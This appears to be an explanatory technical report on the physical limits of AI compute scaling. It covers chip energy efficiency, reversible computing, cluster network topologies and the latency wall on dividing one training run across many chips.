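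Veedrac answered that the fastest GPUs run so inefficiently that halving their power only slightly reduces performance. Nvidia's laptop GPUs, for example, use the same dies as some desktop models but run them at lower power and do more work per joule. Designers could add transistors, run them all more slowly, and get more work from the same power. Veedrac conceded that exponential growth would soon use up this gain. Cannell didn't count the gain, because GPU clock speeds had hardly changed for years and he expected that to continue.

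In the stacking example, the slowed-down layers run at 0.5 volts and 40% of full speed. The power used by one transistor at 0.7 volts and full speed can run about five of these, which together do about twice as much work. Veedrac was right that extra density helps when power is fixed, but Cannell was closer on the size of the effect, since it takes five times as many transistors to double the output and voltage can't fall much further.

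Cannell was less accurate about how much power one chip could use. He thought data-centre GPUs were even more constrained than gaming ones, which then drew about 350 watts, but Nvidia's Rubin now draws 2,300 watts with liquid cooling. Nvidia reportedly added the last 500 watts to make the chip faster, which usually makes each operation use more energy. But for whole sites, energy has become the main constraint, as Cannell's argument would suggest. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Nvidia presented Rubin's speed per 100 MW site instead of per chip in August 2026 and listed work per watt among its main design goals.

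### Cannell's forecast of ten times more operations per joule

In the same exchange, Cannell gave a 65% chance that ordinary GPUs and TPUs would do about ten times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10% chance that they would do 100 times as many. He later attributed a factor of about two to manufacturing and five to better circuits for low-precision arithmetic. The A100, rated at 400 watts, was Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time.

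| Comparison | A100 (trillion operations per joule) | Rubin (trillion operations per joule) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit on both | 0.78 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 8-bit on both | 1.6 | 7.6 | 4.9 |
| 16-bit then, 8-bit now | 0.78 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| 16-bit then, 4-bit now | 0.78 | 15.2 | 19.5 |

Cannell expected most of the gain to come from low-precision circuits, so it is fair to count the gain from shorter number formats. Counted that way, the forecast came true two years early. If the number format has to stay the same, Rubin is still well short of the forecast, and 8-bit efficiency would have to double again by 2028 to meet it. A 100-fold gain by 2028 would require another fivefold improvement even with 4-bit numbers, which is very unlikely.

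The table also shows how much recent progress has depended on shorter numbers. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) measured efficiency on 16-bit numbers and listed Meta's MTIA chip at up to 2.1 trillion operations per joule. Two years later, Rubin does only 1.7 trillion with 16-bit numbers, although Nvidia optimised it for shorter ones. From 4 bits, the length can be halved at most twice more, to 2 bits and then 1, so efficiency will be harder to improve at 40% a year.

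### Epoch AI's forecast of a GPU plateau

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* forecasts when GPUs will stop getting faster because transistors can't shrink any more. Across 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, process size and the number of cores (small arithmetic units) explained almost all the growth in speed on 32-bit numbers. The researchers extended both trends until each reached a limit. They expected process size to stop shrinking somewhere between 0.7 and 3 nm, and the number of cores to stop growing when each core had about as few transistors as past designs had managed. In their simulations, the median dates for these limits were 2030 and 2033, and GPU speed levelled off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

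Rubin is already in that range. NVIDIA gives 32-bit rates of 67 trillion FLOP/s for the H100's generation, 80 trillion for Blackwell and 130 trillion, or 1.3 × 10¹⁴, for Rubin. If that growth of about 18% a year continues, GPUs would reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the late 2030s. The forecast could still prove right, but it matters less for AI than it seemed to because it leaves out tensor cores. Rubin's tensor cores process 4-bit numbers at about 270 times its 32-bit rate.

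The forecast's measure of size is a bigger weakness. Epoch AI used the names of process nodes to approximate transistor size because the two had shrunk together in the past. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that IBM announced a "sub-1 nanometer" process in June 2026. Despite its name, the process is less than twice as dense as IBM's 2 nm process from 2021. The generation imec calls A7 will match Epoch AI's 0.7 nm floor in name, and imec plans three more generations after it.

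### How efficient ordinary silicon could become

Ho and colleagues, who published their study with Epoch AI, estimated the limit for CMOS, the standard way of building logic from pairs of n-type and p-type transistors. They added the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging wires. In simplified form,

energy per operation = N × (Q + c × L × V²)

where N is the number of switches per operation, Q the energy of each switch, c the capacitance of a wire per unit length, L the length of wire charged per switch and V the voltage. They found that leakage would be small enough to ignore. The table shows the ranges they used for an ideal chip doing 4-bit arithmetic.

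| Quantity | Best case | Worst case | Chips in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (joules) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁶ or more |
| Switches per operation | 30 | 3,000 | – |
| Wire capacitance (femtofarads per µm) | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Wire per switch (nm) | 12.5 | 190 | about 240 |
| Voltage | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

They then drew random values from these ranges many times. The geometric mean of the results was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, or 0.21 fJ each, with a standard deviation of about a factor of five in either direction. The H100 can't do 4-bit arithmetic, so they assumed that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, which made the limit about 207 times as efficient as the H100. They also gave the Landauer limit as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is kT without the ln 2, but this error is small compared with their other uncertainties.

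Rubin can do 4-bit arithmetic, so it can be compared directly with the limit, which is about 310 times Rubin's 15.2 trillion operations per joule. The gap looks larger than it did in 2023, even though chips have improved, because the earlier conversion from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic assumed a larger speedup than the 8.75 times that Rubin achieves.

Reaching the central estimate would take much more than the industry now plans. The best case for wires assumes transistors only 2.5 nm apart, which is hard to reconcile with tunnelling. If designers instead reached 0.5 volts and 190 nm of wire per switch, kept today's capacitance and used 300 switches per operation, the wires alone would use about 2.9 fJ, only 23 times less than Rubin uses in total. Neither figure includes fetching data from outside memory, which would reduce the gain on real jobs.

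At 40% a year, room for a 23-fold improvement would last about nine years, and room for a 310-fold improvement about 17. Continuing the trend to 2030 requires less than a fourfold improvement, so CMOS limits are no obstacle before then. Twenty years at the same rate would require an 840-fold improvement, which is well above the central estimate but within its margin of error. The 100-layer chip would need about twice the improvement over the H100 that Ho and colleagues thought most likely.

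### Reversible computing

All these CMOS estimates assume that a chip loses the energy of every switch as heat. Reversible computing would avoid much of that loss. An ordinary adder discards information, because an output of 4 could have come from 2 and 2 or from 1 and 3. A reversible adder erases nothing, because it keeps one of the inputs along with the sum, so the other can be recovered by subtraction.

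Landauer thought that such leftover data would quickly fill a computer's memory. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) describes the solution his colleague Charles Bennett found in 1973. The computer calculates an answer, copies it and then runs the calculation backwards, which undoes the leftover data instead of erasing it. This takes twice as long, but Bennett showed in 1989 that slightly more memory could save much of the extra time.

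The circuits must also change voltage gradually. Charging a capacitance C from a supply fixed at voltage V wastes CV²/2 of energy, however low the resistance R of the wire. If the supply voltage instead rises steadily to V over a time t much longer than RC, the loss is only about (RC/t) × CV². When t is 50 times RC, the loss is 25 times smaller than with a fixed supply. The power supply must then recover and reuse the energy stored in the circuit, usually by letting it flow back and forth between the two.

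Slow circuits suit AI better than they suit most other computing, because AI work splits easily among many chips. At half the speed, each operation wastes half as much energy, so twice as many chips can do the same work in the same time and waste half as much. By the same rule, cutting the waste to a tenth takes ten times as many chips. Leakage limits the gain, because a slower circuit leaks current for longer during each operation.

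Engineers at MIT built prototype reversible chips in the 1990s. The most advanced one so far is Ice River, a test chip from the London company Vaire Computing. In August 2025 it used about 30% less energy than an ordinary chip doing the same calculation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Michael Frank, who worked on the MIT chips and is now at Vaire, says Ice River is the first to combine reversible logic with an energy-recycling power supply on the same chip. Before the test, Clarke's *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy* reported that Vaire's simulations had predicted a 50% saving.

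Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of 1.77 for a set of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder. If these factors are an ordinary circuit's energy use divided by Ice River's, the savings are 44% and 29%, so the 30% figure probably refers to the adder. The chip ran at 500 MHz, about a quarter of the H100's clock speed, and Vaire made it with a 22 nm process that is more than a decade old.

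A 30% saving equals about one year of progress in ordinary AI chips. Ice River's logic consists of adders and simple storage circuits, which Vaire deliberately left unoptimised. The company is designing a second chip to compete with ordinary logic on speed, power and area. Peddie describes Vaire's hardware as proof of concept in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*. A reversible AI accelerator would also need reversible multipliers and memory on a modern process. Nobody has built such an accelerator, so reversible computing is very unlikely to add much to AI compute by 2030.

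## How thousands of chips are connected

Most of the growth in the largest AI sites comes from installing more hardware. Extra chips help a single training run only if they can exchange results quickly with all the others, which depends on the network that joins them.

### Bandwidth, latency and bisection bandwidth

Bandwidth is the amount of data a link carries per second. Latency is the delay before data sent at one end arrives at the other. Together they give the time a message takes:

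time = latency + message size / bandwidth

On a link with a latency of 5 microseconds (µs) and a bandwidth of 800 gigabits per second (Gb/s), or 100 gigabytes per second, a 10-megabyte message takes 105 µs and a 10-kilobyte message takes 5.1 µs. Doubling the bandwidth would nearly halve the large message's time but shorten the small one's by only 1%.

Bisection bandwidth is a measure of the whole network. It is the total bandwidth of the links between two equal halves of the chips, when the chips are divided so that this total is as small as possible. A network has full bisection bandwidth if all the chips in one half can send data to the other half at their full rate at the same time.

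Chips that train one model need fast connections because they have to combine their results after every batch. Sending a terabyte takes each chip ten seconds at 800 Gb/s, but more than two hours over an ordinary 1 Gb/s office connection. A warehouse with 100,000 accelerators connected at 1 Gb/s could run thousands of small, separate jobs, but if the chips were training one model, they would spend nearly all their time waiting.

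### From the package to the next building

Short links carry more data for less energy than long ones, so engineers connect chips in levels, with the fastest links inside the smallest groups. The bandwidths below count both directions.

| Level | Example | Group size | Bandwidth per chip (TB/s) | Latency (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a package | Nvidia B200 | 2 dies | 10 | below 0.1 |
| Scale-up | Nvidia Vera Rubin rack | 72 chips | 3 | about 1 |
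| Scale-up | Google TPU 8i pod | 1,024 chips | 2.4 | up to 7 hops |
| Scale-out | InfiniBand or Ethernet between Rubin racks | 100,000 chips or more | 0.45 | 5 to 9 |
| Between buildings | Meta's training network | over 100,000 chips | about a third of the scale-out rate at busy times | 5 more per km |

The scale-up network joins a small group of accelerators so closely that software can spread one calculation across all of them. Nvidia's version, NVLink, uses switch chips to connect every GPU in a rack to every other one at full speed. The group has grown from 8 GPUs with the H100 to 72 with Blackwell and Rubin. Nvidia gave a preliminary bandwidth of 3.6 TB/s for each Rubin GPU, but the current specification is 3 TB/s.

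The scale-out network joins these groups. It uses either InfiniBand, developed for supercomputers, or a form of Ethernet adapted to AI. In both, a network card writes data into another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. According to NVIDIA, each Rubin GPU gets 0.45 TB/s on this network, about a seventh of its NVLink bandwidth.

Engineers from OpenAI, Microsoft and three chip companies measured a delay between Blackwell GPUs of 5.09 µs when a message passed through one switch and 6.54 µs when it passed through three (Araujo, Chow et al., 2026, *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*). Bandwidth was about 770 Gb/s in both cases, 96% of the maximum, so crossing the cluster barely slowed large messages.

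Companies often give the links between buildings less than full capacity. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes how Meta joined several buildings into one network for training. The links between buildings have 1/2.8 of the capacity needed for full bisection bandwidth, so if every chip sent data to another building at once, each would get 36% of its normal rate. In the network Meta used for its Llama 3 models, the links between zones had one seventh of the capacity needed for full bisection bandwidth.

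### How a fat tree grows

A switch receives data on one port and sends it out on another. It has a limited number of ports, so a large network needs several tiers of switches. In a simple tree, the few links near the top would have to carry traffic from all the chips. A fat tree avoids this by placing many switches side by side in the upper tiers, so that every tier has the same total bandwidth.

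Suppose each switch has k ports. A switch in the bottom tier connects to k/2 chips below it and k/2 switches above it. With k/2 bottom switches and k/2 middle ones, engineers can build a block, or pod, of (k/2)² chips. Each switch in the top tier has one port for every pod, so the network can have k pods and

k × (k/2)² = k³/4 chips

Two tiers connect k²/2 chips and four tiers connect k⁴/8.

| Ports per switch | Two tiers | Three tiers | Four tiers |
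|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2,048 | 65,536 | 2.1 million |
| 128 | 8,192 | 524,288 | 34 million |
| 512 | 131,072 | 34 million | 8.6 billion |

A cluster that the cloud company Lambda runs in Quebec appears to follow the two-tier formula exactly. *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the cluster's switches have 144 ports each. A full two-tier tree of such switches has 216 of them, 144 in the bottom tier and 72 in the top, and connects 10,368 chips. *光模块股价退潮，AI光互连的革命才刚刚开始* (虎嗅网, 2026) says that a 10,000-GPU cluster needs 216 of these switches.

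Each tier adds a fixed amount of hardware per chip. A network with n tiers needs (2n − 1)/k switches and n links per chip, and its longest path passes through 2n − 1 switches. Adding a fourth tier therefore increases the number of switches per chip by 40% and the number of links per chip by a third. It also puts two more switches on the longest path, which adds about 1.5 µs of delay, judging by the measurements of Araujo and colleagues.

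With a fourth tier of switches, the network could hold 32 times as many chips, with only modest extra power per chip. For each chip, the tier adds one link, with an optical module at both ends, and two switch ports. An optical module for an 800 Gb/s port typically uses about 15 watts, and a 64-port switch without its modules uses about 1,000, so the extra power is 2 × 15 + 2/64 × 1,000 ≈ 61 watts. Rubin has about twice the network bandwidth of one 800 Gb/s link, so it would need some 120 watts, around 5% of the 2,300 watts the GPU itself uses.

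### Splitting the network into planes

Engineers can often avoid the extra tier. A switch chip that handles 51.2 terabits per second (Tb/s) can serve 64 ports at 800 Gb/s or 512 ports at 100 Gb/s. Araujo and colleagues split each GPU's 800 Gb/s connection into eight of 100 Gb/s and put each one on a separate network, called a plane. Two tiers of switches can then connect 131,072 GPUs, while three tiers with 800 Gb/s ports could connect only 65,536. The design needs two-thirds as many optical parts and three-fifths as many switches as a three-tier network.

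Slower links are easier to overload. If a network card sends each message along a single path, two large messages can share a link and take twice as long, even when other links are idle. All the chips in a training run then wait for the slowest message. Araujo and colleagues developed a protocol, MRC, that divides each flow of data among more than a hundred paths and avoids congested ones. OpenAI has used it for a training run on 75,000 GPUs.

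Nvidia has a similar design. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026) gives its maximum size as 128,000 connections with two tiers and 16 million with three. In tests on clusters of about 1,000 GPUs, the network reached 98% of its theoretical bandwidth, and 99% of messages arrived within 8 to 9 µs. The largest simulations had 256,000 connections, so the 16 million figure is calculated from the network's geometry and has not been tested.

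### Torus networks and optical circuit switches

Google connects the chips in its TPU 8t pods in a three-dimensional torus, without packet switches. Each chip has direct links to six neighbours in a grid, and the ends of every row join to form a ring. This arrangement needs mostly short cables, and a chip needs only six links however large the grid becomes.

Messages take more hops to cross a torus than a fat tree, because the farthest chip is halfway round each ring. In *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) calculate that the longest path is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops for 1,024 chips in an 8 × 8 × 16 grid. If Google arranged the 9,600 chips of a TPU 8t pod as 20 × 20 × 24, the longest path would be 32 hops.

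Bisection bandwidth is a bigger weakness. Cutting that grid across the middle of its longest side breaks 400 rings in two places each, so 800 links join the two halves, which have 4,800 chips each. If every chip sent data across the middle at once, six chips would share each link, and each chip could use only 1/36 of its total bandwidth. Doubling the grid in all three directions would halve that share. A torus works well when chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours, which developers can arrange for much of training.

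Some models send each token to whichever chips hold the relevant part of the model, so any chip may need to send data to any other. Google built the TPU 8i for this kind of work, with a different layout named Boardfly. Eight boards of four chips form a group, and direct optical links join up to 36 groups. Data takes at most seven hops between any two of 1,024 active chips, and Google says this cuts latency by up to half for jobs with heavy communication.

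The links between groups pass through optical circuit switches, in which tiny mirrors steer light from one fibre into another. The switches use little power because they never turn the light into an electrical signal, and the same switch works at any data rate. But the mirrors take milliseconds to move, and an 800 Gb/s link carries 100 megabytes in one millisecond, so the switches can't direct packets one by one. Operators instead set up a pattern of links for a whole job. Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* describes how Google's switches automatically rearrange the links around broken hardware.

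Even Google uses packet switches to connect chips in different pods. *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) describes a new network with two tiers and several planes that can join 134,000 TPU 8t chips, or 14 pods. Its bisection bandwidth is 47 million Gb/s, about 350 Gb/s per chip. Google's software can combine several of these networks into a cluster of more than a million TPUs. Google Cloud also offers the network for up to 960,000 Rubin GPUs. These are design capacities, and Google has not said that it has trained a model on that many chips.

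Other layouts could save more hardware. *Multi-Plane HyperX* (Wang, 2026) proposes linking the switches in each plane directly to one another instead of through upper tiers, and finds that this shortens the longest path and costs less than a multi-plane fat tree.

### Why fibre replaces copper

Copper cables are cheap and reliable, and need no lasers. But they lose more of the signal as the data rate rises, because fast-changing currents concentrate in a thin layer at the wire's surface and the insulation absorbs more energy. The loss compounds with distance. If a cable loses 90% of the signal's power in each metre, 1% is left after two metres and 0.1% after three. Doubling the signal's frequency would leave between 0.01% and 0.15% after two metres.

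At 200 Gb/s per pair of wires, unpowered copper cables reach only one or two metres, roughly the height of a rack. Glass fibre loses about 8% of its light per kilometre at any data rate. This difference is a major reason Nvidia packs 72 GPUs into one rack and uses copper inside it and fibre outside.

Nvidia has had trouble enlarging the copper group. Connecting the 144 GPUs in its planned Kyber rack would take more than 20,000 copper cables. *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料* (龙) describes the replacement, a 78-layer circuit board that the compute and switch trays plug into directly. SemiAnalysis reported in July 2026 that problems in making this board had delayed the rack by more than a year, to 2028. Nvidia denied the delay and said its plans had not changed, according to *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026). SemiAnalysis also reported that Nvidia had dropped a stopgap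 that put two racks back to back, because cloud companies thought it would be too hard to maintain.

A larger design would use fibre to join eight racks, for 576 GPUs. SemiAnalysis expects it to arrive late or in small numbers, because Nvidia's optical NVLink switches won't be fully ready until the Feynman generation. Google's pods of 9,600 chips show that large scale-up groups are possible, but they use a torus, which is easier to extend than Nvidia's all-to-all links.

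### Moving the optics next to the switch chip

In most switches, an electrical signal leaves the switch chip and crosses a circuit board to a removable module on the front panel, which converts it to light. The signal weakens and distorts on the way, so the module needs extra circuits to restore it, and these use much of the module's power. Co-packaged optics puts the converters in the same package as the switch chip, which shortens the electrical path from tens of centimetres to a few centimetres or less.

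Nvidia's version also uses shared lasers outside the package. 张 reports in *英伟达CPO交换机全面量产，AI数据中心迈入“硅光时代”！* that this cuts the number of lasers by 75%, and that Nvidia promises five times the power efficiency of removable modules. Its largest model combines four switch chips and has 512 ports of 800 Gb/s.

At 15 watts per 800 Gb/s, the modules at one end of a Rubin GPU's link use about 30 watts. A fivefold reduction would bring this down to 6 watts, saving 24. In a two-tier network, each GPU's data passes through two links with four ends, three of them at switches. Co-packaged switches would therefore save 3 × 24 = 72 watts per GPU, or 72 megawatts for a million GPUs. This is useful but only about 3% of the power the GPUs themselves use.

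Nvidia announced full production of its co-packaged Ethernet switches on 14 August 2026, according to 东方财富网's *英伟达官宣CPO交换机全面量产！硅光新时代来了？* (2026). Broadcom was shipping a rival switch in limited numbers, and the research firm TrendForce warned that low yields and a shortage of packaging capacity could slow both companies, as Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production* reports. Lambda's Quebec cluster, announced in November, is the first large one to run AI jobs on co-packaged switches, according to the companies. The measured power efficiency was up to five times that of removable modules. However, the cluster's 10,000 GPUs are few compared with the largest sites, and 虎嗅网 notes that a few hundred switches don't prove that suppliers can make them in bulk.

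### The delay set by light

Light travels through glass at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so each kilometre of fibre adds about 5 µs of delay. Hollow-core fibres can reduce this to about 3.3 µs, the minimum possible for any signal.

| Length of fibre | Delay one way |
|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.5 µs |
| 1 km | 5 µs |
| 10 km | 50 µs |
| 1,000 km | 5,000 µs |

Switches and network cards cause most of the delay inside a building. About 1.3 km of fibre adds as much delay as the whole 6.54 µs path that Araujo and colleagues measured.

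A million GPUs would fill about 14,000 Rubin racks. If each rack took up 5 m² including aisles, they would all fit in a square 265 metres wide. A cable along two sides would add less than 3 µs of delay. The distance grows with the square root of the number of chips, so the delay would still be under 30 µs with a hundred times as many. Real sites are more spread out because they also need room for power and cooling equipment.

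Faster links make the fixed delay harder to manage. A kilometre of fibre carrying 800 Gb/s has 500 kilobytes in transit at any moment, and this amount doubles when the bandwidth doubles. On a faster link, a sender transmits more data before it receives a signal that a distant switch is overloaded. Khashab and colleagues therefore use hardware in the switches to choose paths within hundreds of nanoseconds.

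### Whether the network limits cluster size

At today's pace of growth, the largest site in 2030 would have about 175 million H100 equivalents. Matching that would take about 20 million Rubin GPUs, or fewer of the faster chips available by then. A three-tier network of 512-port planes can support 16 million connections by Nvidia's figure and 34 million by the fat-tree formula, so the site would probably not need a fourth tier.

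Connecting 20 million Rubin GPUs would take about 1.6 million of today's largest switch chips, or one for every 13 GPUs. With removable modules, the network would use about 340 watts per GPU, or 15% of the GPU's own power use. Co-packaged optics could cut this to about 220 watts. Manufacturers would have to make far more switches and optical parts than they do now, but nothing in the design stops working at that scale. There is much less evidence from practice, since 20 million GPUs is more than 250 times the size of OpenAI's 75,000-GPU run.

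Bandwidth per chip is a more immediate concern than the number of chips. From the H100 to Rubin, 8-bit arithmetic became 8.8 times as fast, but NVLink became only 3.3 times as fast and the scale-out connection only four times as fast. To keep Rubin as busy as an H100, a job has to do two to three times as much arithmetic for each byte it sends. Companies can narrow this gap by adding links and network planes, but this uses more power.

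Latency is hard to reduce. A 10 µs delay hardly matters if a chip waits for data ten times a second, but it would take up half the chip's time if the chip had to wait 50,000 times a second. How much latency limits a training run therefore depends on how finely developers divide the work.

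## How far one training run can be divided

To use more chips in one training run, developers have to give each chip a smaller share of the work. They can't do this forever, because some steps in training can't start until earlier ones finish. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated two limits, one where chips begin to spend much of their time idle and a higher one where adding chips makes no difference.

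### One update of a model

The calculation uses a simplified language model with L blocks, one after another. Each block has two large matrices of parameters, or weights. A token enters the block as a list of numbers. The first matrix turns this into a list about four times as long, and the second returns it to its original length. Real models also compare tokens with one another in every block, but this usually takes a small share of the arithmetic.

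In the forward pass, a batch of tokens goes through all the blocks, and the model predicts which token follows each one. The backward pass then goes through the blocks in reverse order to calculate the gradient, which is how much a small change in each parameter would change the prediction errors. The training software uses the gradient to update the model. For each token, the forward pass takes one multiply-accumulate (MAC) per parameter and the backward pass takes two.

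### Four ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips has a complete copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. The groups then average their gradients, which requires each group to receive about two numbers per parameter, regardless of batch size. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) describes a run on the Aurora supercomputer in which 3,072 GPU tiles each had a copy. The batch was 6.3 million tokens in sequences of 2,048, so each tile processed one sequence per batch. Using more tiles this way would have required a larger batch.

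Tensor parallelism divides each matrix among several chips. Each chip multiplies by its own part and gets only part of the answer, so the chips must combine their results in every block, during both the forward and backward passes.

In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different blocks, and tokens move from chip to chip as cars do along an assembly line. If the whole batch moved together, only one stage would be working at a time. Developers therefore cut the batch into m smaller pieces that follow one another. With N stages, each stage is idle for a share of the time equal to

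(N − 1) / (N − 1 + m)

In a pipeline of eight stages, each stage is idle 47% of the time if the batch is split into 8 pieces, and 10% of the time if it is split into 64. A newer schedule can remove almost all of this idle time. Each stage first calculates the results that other stages need, then calculates the gradients of its own parameters when it would otherwise be idle. This requires about twice as many pieces as stages.

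Expert parallelism works only for sparse models, also known as mixture-of-experts models. Each block of a sparse model has several alternative pairs of matrices, called experts, and each token uses only one or a few of them. Expert parallelism puts the experts on different chips and sends the numbers representing each token to the chips that hold the experts it uses.

The next table compares the traffic each method creates when developers use it alone to split a model eight ways. The model has 100 blocks and 121 billion parameters, and the batch is 4 million tokens. The last row instead assumes a sparse model with matrices of the same size.

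| Method | What the chips send | When they must exchange it | Numbers sent per update (trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradients | Once per update | 1.7 |
| Tensor | Partial results | In every block | 138 |
| Pipeline | Results for each token | Between stages | 0.7 |
| Expert | Results for each token | Between blocks | 8.5 |

Tensor parallelism requires about 80 times as much communication as data parallelism, so developers usually keep it inside a scale-up group such as an NVLink rack. The other methods can use slower links.

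Large runs combine all the methods, because dividing the work in several directions reduces the traffic. The amount of arithmetic in a matrix multiplication is like the volume of a box whose sides are the number of tokens and the two dimensions of the weight matrix. The data that chips have to move is like the box's surface. Cutting the box in one direction gives thin slices, which have a lot of surface for their volume, while cutting in all three directions can give cubes, which have the least. But smaller cubes have more surface for their volume than larger ones. A cube half as wide has an eighth of the volume and a quarter of the surface, so a chip moves twice as much data per calculation.

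### Why blocks and updates must run in order

A block cannot start on a token until the previous block has finished with it, because each block's output is the next one's input. The backward pass has the same restriction in the opposite direction. Updates must also run in order, since each one starts from the parameters the previous one produced.

Developers can reduce the number of updates by using larger batches, but only up to a point. The gradient from one batch is an estimate of the gradient for all the data. More tokens make the estimate more accurate, which allows a larger adjustment. Once the estimate is accurate enough, further tokens add little. OpenAI researchers proposed a formula for this in 2018:

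progress per update = maximum progress / (1 + noise scale / batch size)

The noise scale measures how much gradients vary from one example to another. A batch equal to the noise scale gives half the maximum progress per update, one twice as large gives two-thirds, and one ten times as large gives 91%. In this theory, the noise scale is also the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches bring rapidly diminishing returns. Training at that batch size takes twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum amount of data.

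### The latency wall

The shortest possible training time follows from these two sequences. Each block needs two matrix multiplications in turn on the way forward and two on the way back. If each takes at least t_L, including the time for chips to exchange results, then an update takes at least

4L × t_L

no matter how many chips share the work. A model with N parameters also needs a certain amount of data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use 20 tokens per parameter, which DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 found to be roughly the best use of a given amount of compute. With a batch of b tokens, that makes 20N/b updates, so the whole run takes at least

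t_train = 4L × t_L × 20N / b

and the largest model that fits into a given time has

N = (b/L) × t_train / (80 × t_L)

parameters. Training takes 3 MACs per parameter for each of the 20N tokens, or 60N² in total. Substituting for N gives

largest run = (3/320) × (b/L × t_train/t_L)² MACs

The estimate assumes a batch (b) of 4 million tokens, a depth (L) of 100 blocks, a training time of three months (7.9 million seconds) and a t_L of 9 microseconds. This makes b/L 40,000 and t_train/t_L about 8.8 × 10¹¹, so the largest run is about 1.15 × 10³¹ MACs, or 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. The model would have about 440 trillion parameters, and training would take two billion updates of 3.6 milliseconds each.

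About half of the 9 microseconds comes from the GPU, since even a tiny matrix multiplication took 4.5 microseconds on an A100. The other half is for the network. Engineers have since measured a similar delay, about 5 microseconds, between Blackwell GPUs connected through one switch. In large training runs in 2024, one multiplication typically took 1 to 10 milliseconds, so these delays took up less than 1% of the time.

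The formula squares its terms, so halving t_L, doubling the batch or doubling the length of the run would each quadruple the wall, while doubling the number of blocks would cut it to a quarter. A nine-month run could reach 2 × 10³² FLOP.

### The earlier fall in utilisation

A run at the wall would use its chips very poorly. Keeping every stage of a pipeline busy requires splitting the batch into about 2L pieces in each update. Each stage does the work of six multiplications on each piece, two forward and four backward, so the update takes at least 12L × t_L instead of 4L × t_L. This reduces the largest model to a third of its size and the largest run to a ninth, or about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

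Bandwidth becomes a limit sooner. Doubling a model's parameters quadruples the arithmetic, because the model also needs twice as many tokens. To finish in the same time, developers need four times as many chips, but the matrices have only twice as many numbers, so each chip's share of them halves. An H100 server with eight GPUs needs a share of each matrix at least 26,400 numbers wide and high, and it needs to process about 590 tokens at a time. With less, it has to wait for its memory or the network.

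For the same batch, depth and training time, these conditions limit a run with good utilisation to about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which corresponds to 12.6 trillion parameters and 2.4 million H100s. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also simulated training in more detail to find the size of run at which utilisation falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. This limit was again 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for H100s. It was higher for the older A100s, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because arithmetic sped up more than the links between servers did between the two generations.

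More chips still help beyond this first limit. If bandwidth is the constraint and developers can split the work in three directions, eight times as many chips run at half the utilisation and so do four times as much work. At the latency wall, utilisation falls in proportion to the number of chips added, so eight times as many do no extra work. Falling utilisation therefore wastes chips and electricity, but if money is no obstacle, only the latency wall stops a run from growing.

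### Faster networks and larger batches

The simulation also tested improved hardware. The table gives the size of run at which utilisation falls below the 80% mark.

| H100 cluster | Dense model (FLOP) | Sparse model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| As sold | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| Tenfold lower latency | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| NVLink between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| NVLink between all GPUs and tenfold lower latency | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |
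| Unlimited network bandwidth and tenfold lower latency | 9 × 10³¹ | 6 × 10³² |

For dense models, improving bandwidth helps much more if latency improves too, and vice versa. A tenfold cut in latency would also raise the wall by a factor of 100, to about 2 × 10³³ FLOP. That cut is probably close to the limit of anything like present technology, because the total delay would then be only a few times as long as one access to a chip's memory.

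A run could be divided further if its batches were larger. In the main simulations, the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of a run's compute, so a thousandfold larger run can use batches about three times as large. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek found in 2024 that the best batch size grew with roughly the cube root, which would make the batches in that run almost ten times as large. With that rule, utilisation on ordinary H100 clusters holds steady for runs of up to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, and the wall could be as high as 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered this rather optimistic.

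### What later experiments found about batch size

*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured the critical batch size directly, as the largest batch that did not noticeably raise the loss. The team took saved copies of two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, from various stages of training and trained each copy for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes. The critical batch size followed a similar curve in both models, starting near zero, rising quickly and levelling off at about 17 million tokens. The noise scale, which many developers had used as a substitute, was too low by several orders of magnitude. When the team retrained the smaller model with a batch that grew during the run, the model reached a slightly lower loss in 43% fewer updates.

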